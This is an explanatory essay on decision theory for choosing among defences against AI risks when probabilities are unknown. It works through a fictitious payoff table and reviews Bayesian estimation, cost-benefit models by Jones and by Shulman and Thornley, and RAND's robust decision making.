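# Comparing investments against AI threats when the probabilities are unknown

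## The choice to be made, and an example to follow

Governments, charitable funders and AI laboratories pay for defences against harm from artificial intelligence. They fund, among other things, biological defences against pathogens designed with AI help, work on protecting power grids and hospitals from AI-assisted hackers, and research on keeping powerful AI systems under human control. No funder can pay for everything it would like to, so each has to compare these investments. The comparison is hard because nobody knows how likely each threat is as reliably as an insurer knows how often houses burn down. People who study such decisions disagree about how a funder should choose without that knowledge.

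Insurers get their figures by counting how often an event occurred in a set of past cases similar enough to count together. Forecasters call that frequency a base rate and the set of cases a reference class. Databases of AI incidents exist, but they contain no series of catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many questions about AI catastrophe have no clear reference class. Humanity has not gone through the arrival of transformative AI several times, so there are no past successes and failures to count.

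### Four kinds of uncertainty

A roulette player knows every possible outcome and its odds, a condition decision theorists call risk. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (2022), a paper on automated planning, also counts as risk those cases where a person does not yet know the odds but could work them out from data. Pilditch (2024) recounts in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* that psychologists long studied human reasoning with tasks of this sort, such as drawing balls from urns. Because the probabilities were known, experimenters could compare each answer with a correct one. A funder of AI defences cannot check decisions this way, because the probabilities are unknown.

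A person faces ambiguity when they know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, as when they draw from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportion. Enough draws from the urn would turn this ambiguity into risk, where the probabilities are known. There is no such series of draws for AI catastrophes, so a funder who starts without knowing the probabilities will probably still not know them when they have to allocate the money.

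Deep uncertainty goes further than ambiguity because people also lack agreement about what the outcomes are and how much they matter. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page by the American policy research institute RAND, lists three things that experts or stakeholders may not know or be able to agree on: the model that connects causes to effects, the probabilities, and the value of the outcomes. Arguments about AI involve all three. For example, the dispute over whether a highly capable system would come to pursue its own aims is about the causal model, so estimating probabilities more carefully won't settle it.

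A rating scale can make the dispute about values easy to overlook. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. Their top harm rating, "catastrophic", covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, and intangible harms such as a global collapse of democracy. They acknowledge that these harms may not be equivalent, and that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer to a hundred million deaths than to one million. A funder who accepts that revision would treat lasting authoritarian rule as a hundred times worse because of a value judgment, without any new evidence about AI.

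To deal with deep uncertainty, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, asked how people can choose actions today that fit their long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. This change matters because two people with incompatible forecasts may still favour the same action.

Unawareness means that what happens is something nobody had listed as a possible outcome. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that an influenza pandemic topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations nevertheless failed against COVID-19 because planners had not foreseen, or allowed for, its defining feature, transmission by people without symptoms.

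Standard decision theory cannot account for such surprises because it starts from a list of possible states of the world, called the state space, and treats anything off the list as impossible. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) propose giving each state a number between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to one. They also allow for a residual state that stands for everything nobody has described. Since nobody can calculate how an action would fare in an undescribed state, they suggest setting limits on how well or badly it could do there.

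Several of these conditions can apply within one budget. Ordinary cyberattacks are common enough to leave a record, and an analyst might extrapolate from it to attacks by more capable AI systems, though the result would be uncertain. There is no comparable record for a loss of human control over AI, and experts disagree about how it would happen as well as how likely it is.

### Why ranking the threats does not rank the investments

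Governments usually begin with the threats. Mengesha and colleagues describe a "predict-then-act" approach, in which officials rank threats by likelihood and impact and then prepare for those with the highest expected harm. According to Saeri and colleagues, the international risk management standard ISO 31000 similarly advises ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact and allocating effort in proportion.

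This overlooks the difference between the size of a threat and how much a given sum of money would reduce it. If no available project would reduce the largest threat, spending money on it achieves nothing. The same sum may be better spent on a smaller threat that has a cheap and effective remedy.

In Saeri and colleagues' results, the larger of two threats is not the one that precautions reduce more. Their panel judged each risk twice, once assuming that institutions add no further AI-specific precautions and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Without new precautions, the panel gave power centralization (AI concentrating power and resources in a few hands) an 18.0 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. It gave competitive dynamics, roughly an AI race between companies or states, 16.6 percent. With precautions, the figures fell to 11 and 7 percent.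 Power centralization is the larger threat on these numbers, but precautions take about 7 points off it and about 10 off competitive dynamics. A funder who goes by the size of the threat would therefore choose power centralization, while one who goes by the size of the improvement would choose competitive dynamics.

That reversal is not a sound basis for a decision, because the 95 percent intervals around the two starting figures overlap almost entirely (12.1 to 24.8 percent, and 12.0 to 21.6), and Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The reductions are even harder to use. Risks that started high tended to fall furthest, which could mean that the experts think them easier to treat, that mitigation is already under way, or that a high number has more room to fall. The study's design cannot separate these explanations.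 The experts also did not all have the same precautions in mind, because the researchers deliberately kept the description brief and did not tie it to a fixed budget. A funder needs to know how much a particular project would change a risk at a particular cost, and a survey of threats cannot show that.

Saeri and colleagues observe that a measure applied to an AI model itself, such as better protection of its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), can in principle reduce many risks at once. Such a measure is hard to place in a ranking of threats. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd ranks interventions instead of threats. He first looks for those that help, or are at least roughly neutral, according to many perspectives. He then asks which are most neglected relative to their upside, because the next dollar may do little where other funders have already paid for the obvious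 measures.

The same difficulty arises with individual research projects. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, attribute part of the slow progress in AI reliability and security to uncertainty about which technical directions to pursue. People can agree that a threat is serious and still not know which research to pursue.

### A small example

All numbers in the following example are fictitious. The example has the form that Dominitz and Manski give for any decision of this kind: a set of available actions, a set of possible states of the world, and a function that assigns a value to each pair of action and state.

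The actions here are four investments, each a way to use the same fixed budget to reduce harm from AI. Biological defences might consist of vaccine capacity and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Cyber hardening makes critical computer systems harder to break into. Loss-of-control safeguards help people detect and stop an AI system that acts against their instructions. General crisis response pays for emergency staff, communications and legal powers that would be of some use in almost any disaster.

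The states of the world are threat scenarios, each describing a way AI could cause serious harm in enough detail for someone to judge what a given defence would do about it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces six commonly discussed risks step by step from the first hazard to the final harm. Mengesha and colleagues sketch a scenario in which an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. That is enough detail for an official to ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need. The example has three scenarios: a biological attack (B), a cyberattack on infrastructure (C) and a loss of control (L).

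Each pairing of an investment c with a scenario s has a payoff w(c, s), which is the harm the investment averts in that scenario minus the investment's side costs. Payoffs are measured in arbitrary points of harm averted.

| Investment | Biological attack (B) | Cyberattack (C) | Loss of control (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological defences | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Cyber hardening | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Loss-of-control safeguards | 0 | 10 | 100 |
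| General crisis response | 30 | 30 | 15 |

Cyber hardening scores 20 points under loss of control because, in this invented world, a runaway system has to break into other computers to spread. General crisis response helps in every scenario but isn't especially effective in any of them.

Biological defences score highest in scenario B, cyber hardening in C and loss-of-control safeguards in L. General crisis response never scores highest, but a funder can rule out an option without knowing any probabilities only if it is dominated, meaning that another option scores at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. None of the four options is dominated. General crisis response, for instance, scores lower than cyber hardening in C and L, but in B it scores 30 points and cyber hardening scores 10.

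That comparison depends on the table including B. If the planners had not thought of a biological attack, cyber hardening would have beaten general crisis response in both remaining columns, and they would have rejected the more general option without seeing the mistake. Dominitz and Manski warn that a state space smaller than is realistic makes some actions look dominated when they are not. They add that one that is too large has the opposite effect, making dominated actions look undominated.

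The table makes three simplifying assumptions that matter later. First, the whole budget goes to one investment, although a real funder could split it. Second, exactly one of the three scenarios occurs. Adding a future in which none occurs would not help compare the investments, since all four would then avert nothing. Third, and most importantly, everyone accepts the payoffs. The table therefore depicts ambiguity, in which the outcomes are known but the odds are not. It becomes a case of deep uncertainty once two experts fill in the cells differently.

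### Weights, sets and ensembles

A funder can combine the three columns into one score for each row by taking a weighted average of the payoffs. Each scenario's weight is its share of importance, and the weights add up to one. The weights can be subjective probabilities, which are a person's degrees of belief that each scenario will occur. A funder might instead weight the scenarios equally for lack of a better idea, or give more weight to a scenario whose victims have no other protection.

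Published percentages can't always be used as weights. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which adds up to at least 180 percent. The total can exceed 100 percent because several catastrophes could happen within the same five years and the categories overlap. For example, a bioweapon made with the help of AI plausibly falls under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Anyone who wants shares of a single total has to do further work on these figures.

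A funder who cannot defend one assignment of probabilities may still be able to rule some out. The assignments that the evidence does not exclude form a set. With three scenarios, this set can be drawn on a triangle whose corners stand for certainty of B, of C and of L. Every possible assignment is a point inside the triangle or on its edge. If the evidence shows only that L has a probability between 10 and 40 percent, the set is a band across the triangle, parallel to the side that joins B and C. Even a wide band does not protect against unawareness. As Dominitz and Manski note, theories that use many probability distributions still define all of them over the same list of states.

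Analysts also work with ensembles, a word with two easily confused senses. An ensemble can be a collection of models built on different assumptions. Economists who study climate policy run several such models and check whether the result holds across them. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes this as the most common way of dealing with deep uncertainty. An ensemble can also be a collection of simulated futures, which may all come from one model run with different inputs. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* recommends generating thousands of these for AI and designing policies that do well in nearly all of them. In the example, an ensemble of models would give several copies of the table with different payoffs, and an ensemble of simulated futures would give one table with thousands of columns.

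### Four views of how to choose

There is little experience to show which decision techniques suit AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) surveys several from other fields and finds their suitability for the most advanced AI systems largely untested.

Some analysts would have experts estimate the probabilities, even though their estimates lie far apart, and buy whatever has the highest average payoff. Others would set a standard and look for investments that meet it in most futures, as a technique called robust decision making aims to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives similar advice, which is to favour investments with value across scenarios. More cautious analysts consider how badly each investment could turn out and guard against the worst case. A fourth group keeps the whole set of probabilities, or several rival models,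 and looks for conclusions that hold across all of them. Applied to the twelve payoffs in the table, these methods do not all select the same investment.

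## The case for estimating the probabilities anyway

A funder might spend the whole budget on loss-of-control safeguards rather than biological defences, while insisting that nobody can say how likely the threats are. Both investments avert 10 points of harm in a cyberattack, so they differ only in the other two columns of the table. Biological defences avert 90 points in a biological attack, and the safeguards avert 100 in a loss of control. Someone who goes by average payoff would pick the safeguards only if they thought a loss of control was at least nine tenths as likely as a biological attack. The funder may never have formed that view, but has made the same choice as someone who held it.

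Bayesians hold that a rational person has a degree of belief in every relevant possibility and revises it as evidence comes in. They conclude that the funder should write these probabilities down. Colleagues can then dispute them, and the funder can update them on new evidence and reuse them for the next grant. A funder who declines to estimate usually ends up relying on implicit probabilities that nobody can inspect.

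General crisis response is an exception in the table, because no weights make it the best buy. Any weights that rank it above cyber hardening rank biological defences higher still. A Bayesian takes this as a reason not to buy it. Suppose the funder can split the budget and payoffs grow in proportion to the money. Then spending 30 percent on biological defences, 50 percent on cyber hardening and 20 percent on the safeguards averts 32 points in a biological attack, 35 in a cyberattack and 30 in a loss of control, while crisis response averts 30, 30 and 15. In any table of this kind, an option that is best under no weights does worse in every scenario than some split of the others. But payoffs may not be proportional. Half a vaccine factory may protect nobody, and then the split loses its advantage.

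### Why consistent preferences imply probabilities

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey, in work published in 1931, proposed measuring belief by betting. If a ticket pays $1 when the biological attack is the scenario that occurs, a person's probability for the attack is the price at which they would as soon buy the ticket as sell it. If someone pays 40 cents for this ticket and 40 cents each for matching tickets on the cyberattack and the loss of control, they spend $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they receive $1 and lose 20 cents whatever happens. If they instead sell all three at 30 cents each, they collect 90 cents and pay out $1. Only prices that add up to $1 avoid both losses, and such prices behave like probabilities.

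In the early 1950s the American statistician Leonard Savage removed the need for money bets by starting from a person's preferences among actions. He proposed axioms that consistent preferences should meet. One is that the person can rank any two actions, and that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that if two actions have the same result in some state of the world, that state should not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that a person who meets these and some more technical axioms chooses as if they gave each state a single probability and each outcome a single value, and then picked the action with the highest average value.

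Savage's theorem is about consistency. Two funders can satisfy every axiom while one gives loss of control a probability of 1 percent and the other 60 percent, and nothing in the proof favours either. So the theorem supports the claim that a funder should have probabilities, but leaves open whether any particular probabilities are trustworthy.

### Ellsberg's urns

Many people do not choose as Savage's axioms require. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, describes the classic experiment with two urns. One contains half red balls and half blue, and the other contains both colours in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the urn they know, whichever colour they have to bet on. If they prefer it for red, they seem to think that fewer than half the balls in the other urn are red. More than half must then be blue, so they should switch urns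 when betting on blue. They do not switch, so no single probability fits both choices.

Daniel Ellsberg, who published the experiment in 1961, also described a version with a single urn that shows which axiom such people reject. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Given a choice between a prize for drawing red and the same prize for drawing black, most people choose red. If yellow also wins the prize in both options, the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Most people then choose black or yellow, because they know that those balls number 60. But a yellow ball pays the same in both options of each pair, so under the sure-thing principle it should not affect the choice. People who switch are rejecting that principle. In the investment table, the equivalent of the yellow ball is the 10 points that biological defences and the safeguards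 both avert in a cyberattack. Someone who accepts the principle would rank the two investments the same way if both 10s became 50s.

Savage thought that people should correct such choices on reflection. The options pay the same if the ball is yellow. Otherwise, the chooser faces the original choice between red and black and has no new reason to choose differently.

Farber is more sympathetic to the switchers. He argues that, outside a laboratory, two models with completely different implications are a sign that nobody understands the situation. There could be green balls in the urn too, or the promised payoff might never arrive. This is a good reason to distrust the list of outcomes, and perhaps to add a state for surprises, but a weaker reason to break the sure-thing principle once the list is settled. A preference for known odds would also draw an AI budget towards threats that already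 have a record, such as ordinary cyberattacks, and away from loss of control, which has none, even if loss of control were more dangerous.

### Equal weights, and the value of finding out

With equal weights of one third, the safeguards have an average payoff of (0 + 10 + 100) / 3, or 36.7 points. Biological defences average 33.3, cyber hardening 30 and crisis response 25, so the safeguards rank first by 3.3 points.

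A planner who gives every threat equal weight is still taking a position on how likely the threats are. The weights also depend on how the planner divides up the threats, since splitting the cyberattack column in two would raise the total weight on cyberattacks from a third to a half.

The same arithmetic can be used to value research. Suppose that a study could reveal which scenario will occur before the funder buys anything. The funder would then buy the defence that suits that scenario, averting 90 points with biological defences, 60 with cyber hardening or 100 with the safeguards. The three scenarios are equally likely, so the funder would avert 83.3 points on average, compared with 36.7 for the best choice without the study. The difference, 46.7 points, is the expected value of perfect information, and in this example it exceeds the average payoff of any single defence. If payoffs are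 proportional to money, the funder could spend just under 56 percent of the budget on the study and still avert more harm on average than by buying defences without it.

Any real study could be wrong. One that identifies the right scenario 60 percent of the time, and otherwise picks either of the wrong ones with equal chance, would raise the average by 16.7 points, to 53.3. That gain would justify spending about 31 percent of the budget on the study. Delay also reduces the study's value. If there is more than a 31 percent chance that the attack will come before the study is finished, while no defences are in place, the funder does better to buy the safeguards at once.

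Research is worth nothing for this decision if no result could change it. A study might establish that the cyberattack has a weight between 25 and 40 percent, with the rest shared equally between the other scenarios. The safeguards come first anywhere in that range, so the funder would buy them with or without the study. A funder can only tell whether a study could change the decision by first stating some weights. Without them, "more research is needed" is true of every threat and doesn't help the funder decide which study to pay for or when to stop researching.

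### How much of national income?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) uses the Bayesian approach to calculate a budget. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a statistical life, a figure based on what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in their own risk of death. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He grants that the analogy has many limits.

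In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. After some years the catastrophe either happens, once, or does not, and a survivor enjoys the rest of a normal life. The person should spend until one more dollar buys as much in extra survival as it would in consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into a short formula:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious figures of 1 percent for δ, 0.01 for η and 180 for v, the product of the three is 1.8 percent, so spending should be a little under 2 percent of GDP.

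For the full calculation Jones needs to say how risk responds to money, and assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

The risk with no spending is δ₀, and φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove. If N people each spend x, the removable part shrinks exponentially at a rate set by α, so each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. Jones derives α from a more intuitive number, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on it. His baseline assumes a 1 percent risk over ten years, half of it removable, with ξ also at one half and no weight on future generations. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP each year for a decade, which would still leave a risk of 0.67 percent.

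| Change from Jones's baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| One fifth of the risk removable, instead of half | 5.9% |
| Four fifths removable | 20.8% |
| Less effective spending (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% |
| More effective spending (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Twenty years until the danger passes | 10.2% |
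| Some concern for future generations | 29.5% |

Better technology can reduce the best level of spending, as in the row for ξ = 0.8, because society gets most of the available safety for less money. Poor technology can also reduce it, because the money buys too little safety. Jones shows that the best amount is zero when ξ × T × W falls below 1, where T is the number of years and W is the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, as a multiple of a year's GDP per person. At the baseline, W is 0.6 and the product is 3. If spending were five times less effective, with ξ at 0.1, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. At ξ = 0.2, the best budget is still 7.2 percent of GDP, so the answer depends heavily on ξ, which nobody has measured.

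Jones handles this difficulty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the uncertain inputs at random many times and records the spread of results. He drew the risk from between 0 and 2 percent, the removable share from between 0 and 100 percent, and the other main inputs from similarly wide ranges. Over 10 million draws, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of draws and exactly zero in 33.1 percent. When he let the risk range up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

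Jones's figure of 8.1 percent is an average of the budgets from many draws, each of which is right for someone who knows that draw's inputs. A government that doesn't know the inputs has to pick one budget for all the draws, and the budget with the highest expected value may not equal that average. The result is therefore better evidence that some substantial spending is justified than that 8 percent is the right amount. The model also doesn't rank one defence against another, because it treats everything that reduces AI risk as a single purchase. To compare cyber hardening with loss-of-control safeguards, a funder would need a separate curve for each.

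### A cost-benefit test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley examine a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They rely on near-misses, trends and published estimates rather than frequencies. They take their risks over a century from the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Combining these risks and spreading them evenly over the decades gives about a 1.85 percent chance of catastrophe in the next ten years. An American's chance of dying in one is about 1 percent.

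Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, each of whom has at least a five in nine chance of dying if the catastrophe happens, that saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. If the government pays every cost at the start and gets every benefit at the end of the decade, as they assume, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, and with less severe assumptions the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

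The benefit depends on the 0.1-point reduction in risk, and the 1.85 percent figure only limits how large that reduction could be. Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-point figure with a thought experiment. They ask the reader to picture a huge set of worlds that match the available evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000. They call this a low bar. On their own cautious figures, the package would break even at about one world in 1,600, which leaves some room for error, but not much unless one also accepts the more generous assumptions.

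AI measures account for up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise. On the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI safety would pay for itself if it prevented a catastrophe in one world out of about 65,000. Defenders of AI funding can cite this low threshold, but sceptics can answer that almost any proposal would meet it if it came with a story about how it might prevent a catastrophe. They can add that nobody can tell one chance in 65,000 from one in a million by thinking about imaginary worlds.

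Shulman and Thornley's case for the pandemic measures is better supported, because it doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the annual chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect the measures to cost.

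### Building up an estimate for cyberattacks

An analyst can divide a threat into parts that people know something about, instead of estimating a single overall probability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they calculated the expected yearly loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. They broke the chance of success down into the steps of an attack, such as getting into the network and moving around inside it, and assumed that an attack fails if any step fails.

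Murray and colleagues first estimated each quantity for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using past incidents and threat reports. Then they asked how the quantities would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular tasks in two tests of hacking skill. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Each expert gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values and a level of confidence, discussed the results with the others in a workshop, and then estimated again. This is a form of the Delphi method, which aims to let experts learn from one another's reasons. One scenario could require 50 estimates from each person, so for the other eight scenarios the team used a language model prompted to answer as five different experts.

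A Monte Carlo simulation combined the answers. Each run picked one expert and drew every quantity from that expert's ranges, so an optimist's guesses were not mixed with a pessimist's. With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute the falls partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in the estimates, which often had narrower ranges than the baseline and so excluded the largest losses and lowered the average.

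No single quantity accounted for most of the uncertainty. The experts disagreed more about the number of attackers and the amount of damage than about the chances of success, which may only be because a probability cannot exceed one. They also disagreed more when the hypothetical AI system was more capable. In the ransomware scenario, where the two groups could be compared, human experts predicted far larger increases in losses than simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

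In the human estimates, a few very costly runs pulled the average loss above the 75th percentile of the simulated results. A funder who ranks threats by expected value would therefore be relying mostly on the extreme cases, which experts know least about. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and hope instead that published figures will help experts find exactly where they disagree. Their models also estimate the harm from attacks but not how much of it a given defence would prevent. The models help describe the cyberattack scenario, but someone would still have to work out the payoffs.

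### Can a funder do without the numbers?

Several of the same researchers make a general case for estimating. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. The example partly supports this, because a funder who has the table but no weights, and can afford only one investment, is no closer to choosing one. Estimates would also show at which step of a scenario AI adds most to the danger, and which unknown quantity most deserves study. Touzet and colleagues do not claim that numbers are more accurate than words, and they warn that people tend to give figures too much credit, especially when the figures look precise.

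A funder can guard against false precision by estimating coarsely. For events with no history, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad bands, each covering a factor of ten, in place of single probabilities. Whether such bands are enough depends on how close the two investments are in value. Biological defences would clearly be a better investment than the safeguards if a biological attack fell in the band from 1 to 10 percent and loss of control in the band from 0.01 to 0.1 percent. If both fell in the same band, the estimates would not help the funder choose, because the choice depends on whether the probability of one threat is above or below nine tenths of the other's.

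Farber points out that standard cost-benefit analysis was made for harms whose probabilities analysts can state with reasonable confidence, and runaway AI is one of his examples of a harm that does not fit. Leaving the catastrophe out of the analysis may skew the whole result. He was criticising the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US government's guidance on analysing regulations. Under that version, an agency facing very large scientific uncertainty may present several scenarios without saying how likely each is. It should also consider further research before making a rule if the uncertainty significantly affects the conclusion, which is an application of the value of information. But Farber found no guidance on how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them afterwards.

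The Office of Management and Budget, which issues the circular, replaced the 2003 text in November 2023 (OMB, 2023). Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed in January 2025, directed the office to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one, so Farber's complaint is topical again. A related document, Circular A-94, covers federal programmes and would be more relevant to a government buying vaccines or funding safety research. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) withdrew that circular's 2023 version too and restored the 1992 one.

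Bayesians can answer Farber that leaving a number out of a calculation does not make the calculation neutral. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) describes a dispute on this point. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of certain air pollution limits, saying that such figures had conveyed too much certainty. Critics accused it of valuing human life at zero. That was somewhat unfair, since Congress had told the agency to set these limits without weighing industry's costs against monetised benefits. A funder dividing a fixed budget has no such instruction, so any benefit it leaves out of the comparison is in effect valued at zero.

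Shulman and Thornley also reply that the estimates need not be very good. Often it is enough to know that a risk exceeds some low value, and one can be confident of that without being confident of the exact figure. This works well for their question of whether governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes, but it helps much less in choosing between defences. Biological defences and loss-of-control safeguards might both pass a cost-benefit test by a wide margin, and a funder with money for only one would still need to know how the two threats compare.

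## The case for options that do acceptably in most futures

General crisis response is not the best investment under any set of weights, but it is the only one of the four that averts at least 15 points of harm in every column of the table. A funder who cannot say how likely the threats are might reasonably prefer an investment that always does some good.

Researchers at RAND have built a family of methods, known as decision making under deep uncertainty, around this preference. These methods use computer models to find out how a policy could fail rather than to predict what will happen. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways in which relying on forecasts goes wrong. People argue over the forecast and never make the decision, or they trust it and pick a policy that fails when events turn out differently. *Decision Making under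 Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) adds that prediction-based tools can undermine trust in experts, because surprises are inevitable.

### Models that explore instead of predicting

Steven Bankes of RAND supplied the underlying idea. His *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992) describes an imaginary case in which American military chiefs want a better way to choose weapons, so they commission a combat simulation that includes everything that might affect a battle. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs. The staff can run only a few cases and cannot properly check how far the results depend on the assumptions. They eventually abandon the model and start work on its successor.

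Bankes blames such failures on a confusion between two uses of models. RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), which made the distinction widely known, describes the first use, now called consolidative modelling, as consolidating knowledge into a package that predicts behaviour. Engineers can often test such a model against the real thing and then trust its predictions, but nobody can run that test for most systems that policymakers care about. In the second use, exploratory modelling, analysts accept that many different models and inputs fit what they know, and they run a large number of them to see which conclusions depend on which assumptions.

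Bankes treats each model run as an experiment on the model, not a forecast. The product of a study is the argument an analyst can build from the runs. Sometimes a policy comes out ahead even when the analyst makes every disputed assumption unfavorable to it, so the disputes need not delay the decision. Shulman and Thornley take this approach when they test spending on catastrophes with deliberately cautious figures. In other cases, the runs show where extra spending makes a difference, and the analyst can concentrate there.

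Bankes also warns that modellers tend to represent in detail what they know how to model and leave out the rest. In an AI budget, this bias would favour work on cyberattacks over work on loss of control. Adding detail does not correct it. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) gives the example of a model that forecasts Ukrainian farm output, whose builders may be tempted to separate wheat from rye and buckwheat and to believe that this makes the forecast more accurate.

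Popper is as worried about organisations as about models. Junior analysts know how shaky their sources are, but the summaries they pass to their superiors leave out some of that doubt. The economist Herbert Simon called this uncertainty absorption, and Popper suspects that putting probabilities on intelligence can have the same effect. Scenarios can also hide uncertainty. The US defence department negotiates an official set among the armed services, and once they have agreed on it nobody wants to reopen the discussion, so any uncertainty the set omits is left out of the planning.

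### Robust decision making, step by step

Robust decision making is RAND's main procedure for using exploratory models. Analysts begin by working with the people who have to make the decision to list the available choices, the uncertain factors outside anyone's control, the measures of success, and the relationships among these. The investment table has only one uncertain factor, the threat scenario that occurs. A real analysis would have many more, such as the number of capable attackers and the time hospitals take to install security updates.

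The analysts then generate futures, each of which is one combination of values for the uncertain factors. In a study of climate policy by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, which Mogensen and Thorstad describe in *Tough enough?* (2020), some inputs needed only one value, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide before industrialisation, about 280 parts per million. Others had a range, such as the elasticity of economic growth with respect to energy costs, which could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.1. There were far too many combinations to run, so the researchers used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 that could represent the rest.

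The selection of cases can determine the result. RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling* calls the choice of a finite sample from endless possible cases the central problem of the approach. Since nobody can validate the models themselves, researchers have to defend how they chose the models, sampled from them and drew conclusions from the runs.

Next, the computer runs every policy in every future. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two. They scored each policy by its regret, the gap between its result and the best of the three results in that future. They call a policy robust if it has low regret in most futures. Minimax regret, by contrast, is based only on each policy's largest regret.

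The analysts now look for the conditions under which each policy does badly, and set out what it would cost to avoid them. Robalino and Lempert found that the combined policy can beat the tax alone if people differ in their preferences and either the technology brings growing returns as its use spreads or people learn about it by adopting it. A government can then check whether its own economy meets these conditions.

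Finally, the analysts look for counterexamples in the futures they had left out, revise the policies and repeat the process. Participants can propose new options at any stage. This step is meant to produce options like the split budget from the previous section, which does better than crisis response in every scenario if payoffs grow in proportion to money.

### Finding the conditions under which a policy fails

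A table of several thousand runs is of little use to a minister. Scenario discovery, usually done with the patient rule induction method (PRIM), reduces the table to a short description of the futures in which a policy fails.

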